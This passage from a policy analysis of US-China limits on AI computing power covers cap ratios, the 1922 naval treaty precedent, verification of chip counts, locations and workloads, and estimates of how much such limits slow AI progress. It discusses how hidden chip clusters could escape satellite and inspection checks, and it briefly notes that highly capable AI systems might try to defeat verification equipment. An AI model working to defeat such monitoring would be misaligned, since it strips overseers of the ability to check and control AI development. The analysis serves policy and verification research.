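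annual rise = 7^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 21.5%

| Cap | U.S. to China at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | Total compute over the 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Equal | 7 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Staged convergence | 7 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |

Washington would prefer the proportional cap and Beijing the equal one. Setting the equal cap at 1 unit would require the United States to switch off six-sevenths of its chips, which no president is likely to accept.

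Most of China's gains from staged convergence come late, which weakens an otherwise reasonable-looking compromise. The United States would have about four times as much compute as China during the first five years, and only about 1.6 times as much during the last five. An American president could keep the large early lead and then withdraw. China could also withdraw, after using the early years to build chip factories while the deal limited American compute. Each government would have to trust both the other's present leaders and whoever was in power in year five.

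The later stages would also depend on export controls. If one unit is the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China can use, China would have to add about 4.6 million to fill its year-five cap, or 900,000 a year. Huawei alone will make about that many in 2026, so China could probably manage this with its own chips, although some would wear out. During the second five years, it would have to add about 2.4 million a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about a million in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory. Unless Chinese memory makers did much better than Epoch expects, Beijing would need American chips or foreign equipment to use the compute it had been promised. It could therefore reasonably ask for a written commitment to loosen export controls on the same schedule before it accepted a cap.

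Limits on AI models similarly favor one country or the other, depending on their form. If both countries developed AI at half speed, an American lead of 9 months would become 18 months, because China would need twice as long to make the same progress. If they instead agreed not to build anything better than today's best American model, China could reach that ceiling in 9 months and the lead would disappear. Amodei's waiting period is a speed limit, so it would suit the United States better than China even if both followed the same rule, and Beijing would have good reason to ask for a ceiling instead.

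### The naval ratios of 1922

Governments have agreed on unequal limits before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by naming the ships each country should scrap. His list had 66 ships, with a total of almost 1.9 million tons, and included many that shipyards were still building. The Washington Naval Treaty, which the three powers signed with France and Italy in February 1922, set these limits:

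| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers, tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Hughes based the ratios roughly on the countries' existing fleets, including ships under construction, so they were close to a proportional cap. The treaty also limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and stopped most new battleship construction for ten years.

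Japan's navy had wanted 70%. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, which by this theory was too small to attack. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times the size, which was enough. The two limits differed by 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed.

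Japan accepted 60% for three main reasons. It could not win a shipbuilding race against the much larger American economy. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. Without those bases, an American fleet would have had great difficulty fighting near Japan. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would settle for 60% if he held firm.

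The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships held until it expired at the end of 1936, even though it had no inspections. The competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons each but not in number. All the main navies began building cruisers of the maximum size, and some Japanese and Italian ones exceeded the limit by a tenth or more. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and allowed Japan close to 70% of the American tonnage in these classes overall.

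That concession did not satisfy Japan's naval officers, many of whom regarded any ratio below parity as a national humiliation. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi in November 1930, after a bitter dispute over the London treaty, and Hamaguchi died the following year. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and when the other powers refused it parity, it walked out of the next naval conference. The ratio was only one cause, since Japan's military was taking control of policy anyway, but it gave the treaty's opponents a grievance that voters could easily understand.

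The precedent is moderately encouraging for a temporary limit on AI. An unequal cap prevented a battleship race for about 14 years, longer than most proposed AI limits would last. The precedent also shows that the weaker country may accept less than parity in return for security. For China, a comparable offer might include reliable access to foreign chips or limits on American military uses of AI.

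But China's position would be much worse than Japan's. A ratio of 7 to 1 would give it 14% of the American total, and Japan resented being limited to 60%. Japanese planners also had a theory of how many ships they needed to defend themselves, while nobody knows what share of compute would keep a country safe from a rival's AI. AI chips are outdated after about five years, whereas a battleship could serve for twenty. A country that left a compute agreement could replace its whole stock with better chips fairly quickly, if it had the factories.

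### Three proposals for a binding deal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI until researchers knew how to continue safely. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Larsen and Dean's share cap, published a scenario in July 2026 in which the U.S. and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029. Salib's article is about how to get China to accept a deal.

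| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A | Trade throttling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | The pace of AI progress, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 | The pace of frontier AI in both countries |
| Who takes part | A coalition led by the United States and China, open to other states | The United States and China, then other countries | The United States and China |
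| What the U.S. gives up | Larger models | Its secrets and most of its lead | Permanent first place |
| What China gives up | Larger models | Its secrets and a faster route to superintelligence | Development at full speed |
| Threat behind the deal | Sanctions, with force as a last resort | Destruction of a rival's compute | Restrictions on trade |

MIRI's draft sets very low thresholds. It bans training above 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the one in California's law, and allows runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. Abilene can perform 10²⁴ 16-bit operations in about 45 minutes. Any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be registered and placed in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a smaller hidden group would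 take even longer to break the ban.

An equal ceiling far below both countries' current levels would avoid most of the argument about ratios. Neither country could train a better frontier model, so the American lead would not grow. The United States would still have better existing models and more chips to run them on, which would leave China second in the use of AI, but that is a smaller problem than being second in a race towards superintelligence. However, both governments would have to give up most of what they are now competing for, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist.

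Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is closer to staged convergence. Under the plan, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. They then develop AI slowly, in view of one another. In announcing the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

Plan A answers China's main objection, but the United States would have to give up its lead and publish research that American companies spent billions of dollars on. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States would give up less than it seems. It expects the winner of a race to have only a small lead, and it thinks that even a victory with well-behaved AI would give a tiny group enormous power. The forecast of a small lead is plausible for models but less so for chips, where the American advantage is large. The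 AI Futures Project also expects the world economy to grow about 200-fold in the 2030s under the deal, or about 70% a year. Growth anywhere near that rate would make even a country in second place extremely rich, but it would be far faster than anything in economic history.

Publishing all AI research also conflicts with the one aim Bessent stated in May. Chinese officials could read American research, but so could any non-state group that wanted to build a dangerous model. Such a group would still need chips, which is one reason such a deal has to control hardware as well.

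A reader commenting on the announcement objected that Plan A seems to assume American leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and its connection with China by 2028. The reader thinks a government frightened enough to sign the deal would be more likely to take over the AI companies. That seems possible, but a takeover would not rule out a deal and might make one simpler, because Washington would no longer need a separate law to bind private developers.

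Trade throttling could give China a reason to sign. Salib argues that the United States must be prepared to threaten China with restricted trade to encourage a mutual deal. In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, each country gains one point by racing, whatever the other does. A trade penalty worth more than one point would therefore make restraint the better choice for China. The penalty would not change the American incentive to race, so Beijing would want an American law that bound American developers, or a threat of its own. China can already threaten to restrict rare earth exports, and in principle each country's threat could hold the other to the deal.

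Such threats have a poor recent record. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its own to 125%. About a month later they cut the new tariffs to 30% and 10%, because both economies were suffering. Chinese officials have good reason to doubt that Washington would keep up a much longer embargo over the pace of AI research, especially if it raised prices for American voters. Xi would also find it hard to accept a cap under an open threat after insisting on respect and fairness.

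A threat might work better with an offer. If Salib is right that China will not accept permanent second place, Washington would have to offer it a way to avoid that, such as a cap that rises over time and the chips to reach it. American policy currently does the opposite. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that remote access had been "curtailed".

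## Could each government check that the other was keeping to a limit?

Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to sign a limit on compute that the other could break without being detected. To check a limit, a government has to find out how many AI chips exist, where they are, and what they are computing. In 2026 outsiders can count most of the world's AI chips and find the largest data centres without anyone's permission. It is much harder to tell what a known data centre is computing. For now, that requires inspectors inside the building with access to almost everything, unless the chips are switched off.

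*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance and sorts them by the cooperation they need. A government can use satellites without the other's cooperation, but it needs permission to send inspectors, and controls built into chips require an agreement about hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the one by Wasil and colleagues, and examines how well each method would work as the amount of compute needed to break a limit shrank. It concludes that finding hidden chips would fail first.

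### How many chips exist?

Governments can start counting chips at the factories, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the memory they use. These companies' records show how many chips they finished and who bought them. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each new chip from fabrication through packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre, which would require an international registry of serial numbers. No such registry exists, but for chips made by TSMC the obstacles are more political than technical.

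Koopmanschap and Barten report that even without a registry, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It assigned another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

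China's own production is harder to count because the factories and most of their customers are in China, which publishes little about either. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The Institute for Progress expects 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, according to David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute. A B300 is a Blackwell chip with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the upper figure is about 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate. The two groups may convert Huawei's chips differently, but a treaty could not be based on either estimate. Beijing would have to give inspectors the production records of SMIC and China's memory makers. Inspectors could also work backwards from demand by estimating how much compute China needs to train and run its models, as ChinaTalk set out to do in a companion to its count of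 chips.

### From a counting error to a hidden cluster

The basic sum is

undeclared chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips declared

Suppose factory records show 20 million H100s, owners have scrapped 1 million, and governments declare the other 19 million. The sum comes to zero. But if the factories really made 3% more chips than the records show, 600,000 are missing. At 40% utilisation, the 16-bit operations they could perform in a year are

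600,000 × 9.9×10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15×10⁷ ≈ 7.5×10²⁷

| Error in the production count | Undeclared H100s | Power needed | Operations in a year | Training runs of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 0.28 GW | 2.5×10²⁷ | 25 |
| 3% | 600,000 | 0.84 GW | 7.5×10²⁷ | 75 |
| 5% | 1 million | 1.4 GW | 1.25×10²⁸ | 125 |

California's safety law begins to apply at runs of 10²⁶ operations. The 600,000 chips would reach the much lower ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, 10²⁴ operations, in about 70 minutes. The table may underestimate how fast the chips can compute. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents would perform about 3×10²⁹ operations in 100 days, roughly three times as many per chip as the table assumes.

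Today's estimates are uncertain by more than 3%. The range in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, or more than 6% of the 20 million, and the range for China's total compute is about 3 million wide. Declarations backed by inspections would narrow both ranges. Still, 3% of the 20 million is 600,000 chips. If the United States were hiding that many, its secret cluster would be about a fifth as large as all the compute ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers can use.

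### Where are they?

A chip's location can be checked by timing its replies to messages. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away, so it is not in mainland China. This kind of timing check can show which country a chip is in but not which building, and it works only if the reply really comes from that chip. Nvidia announced optional software for such checks in December 2025. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, covers checks that could be working within about a year on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports growing interest in location checks among American policymakers.

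Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reported in November that Congress was negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The department can choose the mechanism, and one option is "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, sensibly objects that audits have to be random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can prepare. The bill would not cover Huawei's chips or chips that stay in the United States, so an agreement between the two countries would need much more.

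Satellites can find large data centres because the buildings have to get rid of so much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the signs disappear as a site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Can a satellite find it, if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually |
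| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | No |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. In a test, Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

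Electricity records can help, but a large, steady load does not prove that a site runs AI. Smelters and paper mills also draw power day and night, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States has at least 137. China's grid companies are state-owned, so inspectors there would be relying on records kept by the government they were checking.

A single site with 600,000 undeclared H100s would draw about as much power as Abilene, and satellites would very probably find it. Many small sites would be harder to find but less useful for one large training run. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government actively concealing its sites could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of hoping to find rogue data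 centres.

### How large could a secret project be?

The most specific published estimate, from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, is that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that the two governments make their deal in 2029, that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently, and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well. A reader quotes these figures, along with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*.

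In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the median project would have less than 1% of the total. It would still be larger than Abilene is today and could perform about 1.9×10²⁸ 16-bit operations a year. The estimate doesn't count the chance that the United States would find the project later. The U.S. government would probably suspect the project well before it had unambiguous evidence, and would have to decide how to respond.

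The rest of the plan is demanding. It would track 98.5% of chips at audited sites, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), and it assumes about ten years before anyone could build up large amounts of untrackable compute. The AI Futures Project says many of its team members had different intuitions about secret projects. The published range covers only a secret Chinese project. Beijing would want the same estimate for an American one, and American companies own far more chips from which they could divert a small share.

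MIRI's reply to the fear of cheating is that no single method has to work alone. In its answer to that objection, MIRI combines audits of chip suppliers, satellite images, power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers. A large secret project needs engineers, builders and electricians, and any of them could talk. If each of 1,000 people had a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be

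1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If fear of punishment cut each person's chance of reporting a violation to 0.01%, the chance that at least one person would report it would fall to under 10%, so legal protection matters a great deal. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the institutional ways to verify AI developers' claims. An American engineer could report a company to Congress or the press, unless the project was classified. A Chinese engineer who exposed a state project would face the country's secrecy laws and would probably need asylum abroad. A treaty could promise that asylum, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to welcome it.

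### What are the chips doing?

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposed a way to monitor large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could later repeat parts of the run to check whether the record explained the snapshots. The system was only a design, but many later proposals build on it.

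Engineers have since built parts of such a system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot, which monitors a rack of Nvidia H200s. Devices called network taps copy the data going in and out, and a separate machine repeats some of the calculations. If the results do not match, the chips were not doing the declared work. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on H100 servers with a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes failures as well as successes. Both companies hope to supply this technology. They are testing it on only a rack or a few servers, but it is meant for sites with hundreds of thousands of chips.

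Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the work. If they re-run a randomly chosen share *q* of all jobs, and *n* of the jobs are not what the owner declared, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Re-running one in every thousand jobs, chosen at random, would give a 99.3% chance of catching an owner who had falsely reported 5,000 jobs. This works only if the taps record everything and an honestly reported job gives nearly the same result when re-run, which AI chips do not ensure automatically.

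| Method | What inspectors learn | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workload logs and audits | What the owner recorded for each job | Companies could begin now, but logs alone are weak against cheating |
| On-site inspectors | Whether equipment, code and staff accounts match the declaration | Usable now, if the owner accepts the loss of secrecy |
| Power, heat and network sensors | Whether activity looks like training or ordinary use | Sensors exist, but rivals have not tested them on each other |
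| Re-running samples | Whether declared jobs really ran | Small pilots |
| Cryptographic proofs | The same, without seeing the model | Too slow for routine use on large models |
| Controls built into chips | Whether chips stay within set limits | Designs and early versions, not yet secure enough to rely on |

The logs come closest to the disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose for American companies. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a developer that appears to meet their 15% cap could be using 21% of its compute for capabilities research, 40% more than the cap allows.

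Until verification tools mature, the safest but most expensive arrangement is to power down any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires this and has inspectors keep checking that the chips stay off. *Article VII*, a commentary on a similar draft treaty, explains that current remote monitoring probably has security flaws that would let owners bypass it. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reaches the same conclusion. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and the data centres could restart once better tools were available. The AI Futures Project's plan allows one to two years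 to develop those tools.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors who could read digital records, question employees and examine the hardware would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. This is convincing when a government inspects companies on its own territory, as it does with banks and nuclear plants, but less so when the inspectors work for a rival power. The article leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

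### Why are research and everyday use harder to check?

A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips constantly exchange updates to the model. Ordinary use is different, because a small group of chips can answer each request separately. MIRI's draft would use this difference by restricting the connections between chips. An update to a model with a trillion parameters takes about a terabyte at 8 bits per parameter. Over a connection limited to 10 megabytes per second, sending it would take

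10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

The text of a chatbot's answer would pass through the same connection almost instantly. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so inspectors would have to update such a limit over time.

Research experiments don't leave comparable signs for inspectors to detect. Many are small and short, and a safety experiment can look the same as one meant to make models more capable. Some of the most valuable results are ideas that can be written down in a few pages. To enforce the research limits in MIRI's draft, inspectors would need to interview scientists and know where they work, as well as have data from the chips.

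A limit on running models is also hard to check, because permitted software may be doing forbidden work. An agent that improves an AI model and an agent that repairs a customer's website may run the same model on the same chips. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to read the agents' instructions and output, including customers' data. Training now also involves running models in large numbers and learning from the results, which makes it even harder to separate permitted from forbidden work. This would complicate checks on Amodei's waiting period or any ban on recursive self-improvement.

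Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two goals for verification. One is to show that chips run only approved models, which would support a complete pause on training. The other is to show that training stays within agreed restrictions, which is probably harder but would let some training continue. The AI Futures Project would start with the first. Lui's warning against relying on it alone is reasonable, because a pacing agreement would slow training rather than stop it, and so would need the second.

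### Inspection and secrecy

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 their disagreement over a complete test ban centered on how many inspections to allow. Underground explosions could look like earthquakes, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union feared spying and would accept no more than three. They never agreed on a number. That August they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, and went on testing underground. An AI agreement might similarly cover large training runs but not research.

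Inspectors at an AI laboratory could learn even more than inspectors at a missile base. To recognise forbidden training, they may need to see the code, the data and how the model works, which are what competitors most want. Engineers can limit how fast information leaves the inspection equipment, but this protects the model itself better than it protects the methods used to train it. At one kilobit per second, copying a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter would take about 250 years, while copying a page of notes on a new training method would take about 16 seconds.

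*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a technical design published by MIRI, tries to reduce the trust each side needs. The machines that repeat calculations would sit in a sealed environment with no outside connection. Small, simple devices would record the evidence and control what left that environment, and each side could check these devices far more easily than a modern AI chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) proposes a jointly verified data centre that could check confidential information and report only the answer. Nuclear inspectors used a simpler version of this idea under the New START treaty, when they counted Russian and American warheads beneath covers that hid the design.

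Military computing is the hardest to check. A reader commenting on *An international AI slowdown is ready* pointed out that classified sites would not be open to inspectors, and expected national security agencies to resist giving up an advantage. Harack and colleagues see severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons, since checking a drone's software could reveal how to defeat it. The two governments could exempt military sites but cap the number of chips that enter them. The amount of unmonitored compute would then at least be known, but exempting even 1% of the world's 20 million chips would allow 25 training runs a year of 10²⁶ operations each.

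Scher and Thiergart warn that verification equipment may be very difficult to protect from highly capable AI systems trying to defeat it. They also list verification methods that need research now to be ready later, which is a good argument for starting that research before there is a treaty.

The two countries have few official bodies that could do this work together. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI. The American evaluation process, which began with an executive order in June 2026, is voluntary and focuses on cyber risks, while in China at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake in the question. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Chinese and Western researchers have already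 started work on verification. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, they published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust.

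## Do limits on computing power slow the development of dangerous AI?

A limit on computing power that both governments could verify would probably slow the development of dangerous AI by anything from a few months to a few years, depending mostly on what it covers. A cap on the size of training runs would still let developers look for methods that produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. Finding those methods also takes computing power, but nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how much.

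### More compute or better methods?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. Better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of two to six a year. The two multiply:

effective compute = training operations × efficiency of the methods

Freezing the size of training runs would slow AI progress by about 60% if methods kept improving threefold a year. At that rate, and with the computing used in training growing fivefold a year, effective compute (the product of the two) grows 15-fold. Capability has risen roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, and on that scale larger training runs account for 59% of the growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also cites an estimate that methods improve tenfold a year,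 in which case the freeze would slow progress by only about 40%.

Methods might not keep improving as before, because some of the best ones pay off only in large models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a sevenfold saving in compute, about a fifth of nine years' gains on a logarithmic scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain.

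Most of the remaining gains came from changes whose benefits grow with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for large models extrapolate far beyond what they tested. If they are right, freezing the size of training runs would also slow progress in methods.

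### How much compute does a new method take?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. About half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The experiments behind the transformer took 4×10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 could perform in about 28 hours at 40% utilisation.

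A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computing operations, because they reorganised a calculation without changing its result. Some of these still needed many chips to test. For example, ZeRO, which spreads a model across a large cluster, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. The data don't fully support these conclusions. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and many leave out the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. Barnett acknowledges both problems. OpenAI also used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for work other than final training runs, which suggests that eight chips are not usually enough to develop a method.

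The computing power used to develop new methods is also growing. It rose about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a substantial number of operations. If that trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap near that level could slow research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that there is still no public answer to how far a lack of computing power holds back frontier research.

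### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

If AI agents make research labour cheap, they might compensate for scarce experiments by designing each one better. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a simple version with equal weights,

research input = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Plenty of labour can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the scarcer input holds research back.

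Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from staff numbers, wages and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Counting raw compute, they found a σ of 2.58. They then counted how many experiments close to the size of a frontier model each company could run, and σ came out at about zero. The difference matters a great deal once AI multiplies research labour. Suppose it does so 100-fold:

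| σ | Research input, experiment compute unchanged | Research input, experiment compute cut by three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 34 |

At 2.58, a cap on experiments would barely affect research. At zero, it would remove three-quarters of the research input.

The data are not enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. In their second version, this means assuming that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

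A cap can avoid much of this uncertainty by also covering the AIs that do research, since they run on chips too. Once AI does nearly all the research, cutting the compute for both experiments and these AIs by three-quarters cuts research input by three-quarters, whatever σ is. Larsen and Dean's cap covers both, because it counts a company's internal use of AI for capabilities research.

While people still do part of the work, they may be the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research when compute for AI researchers is unlimited:

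greatest research capacity = human labour ÷ (1 − automated share)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, unlimited compute makes research at most four times as productive as the human team alone. If AI can do 90% of them, the maximum is 100 times. A cap on compute might therefore slow progress only a little today and much more as automation advances, although this model leaves out experiments.

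Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. Their condition is

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of methods on capability > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because methods and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of methods on capability at about 6.5. The remaining term is how much more productive AI research becomes with each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index. It must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%. Their rough estimate is 9% and rising.

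If the stock of chips is fixed, progress gradually slows below the threshold, but above it progress slows at first and can then accelerate. The threshold is uncertain. If methods improve tenfold a year and research effort still only triples, it falls to about 7%, and AI research has already passed it. This gives a government that is going to impose a limit good reason to do so early.

### Where does the one-year estimate come from?

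Larsen and Dean expect their 15% cap to delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by about a year if it starts in January 2027. The delay depends on whether companies obey the cap and how much capabilities research they would otherwise do. A company that used 30% of its compute for this research would lose half of that compute, while one that used 64%, as in their example, would lose about three-quarters.

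A separate model makes it possible to test the estimate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that

pace of progress = research productivity × √(research compute)

Total compute doubles every six months. Half of it goes to capability research, and that research becomes ten times as productive between the first AI that can automate coding and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Without a limit, this transition takes 18 months. With a 15% cap throughout, its length *T* in months is given by

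2^(T/12) − 1 = (2^(18/12) − 1) ÷ √(0.15 ÷ 0.50)

which makes *T* about 25 months. The same model can compare other limits:

| Limit during the transition | Length of transition | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | – |
| Research capped at 15% of compute | 25 months | 7 months |
| Total compute frozen | 32 months | 14 months |
| Both | 58 months | 40 months |

If companies start from Larsen and Dean's 64% instead of 50%, the cap's delay rises to about nine months. That is reasonably close to a year, especially since a cap that began before AI could automate coding would have longer to work. A cap that cut research from 50% to 15% would cause a delay of only about five months if the pace of progress depended on the fourth root of research compute instead of the square root, and about ten months if the pace were proportional to research compute.

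Growth in the number of chips matters more than any of these assumptions. Adding a freeze on total compute to the share cap gains almost six times as much time as the share cap alone, because new chips no longer replace the research compute that the cap removes.

Waiting periods appear weaker than limits on computing power. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait before a company used each new AI model for research delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining a cap on computing power with a waiting period if politics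 allows, since the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect in the long term.

### What does China's experience show?

Chinese developers have worked under a leaky limit on computing power since 2022, while their American competitors have not. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the U.S. government, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

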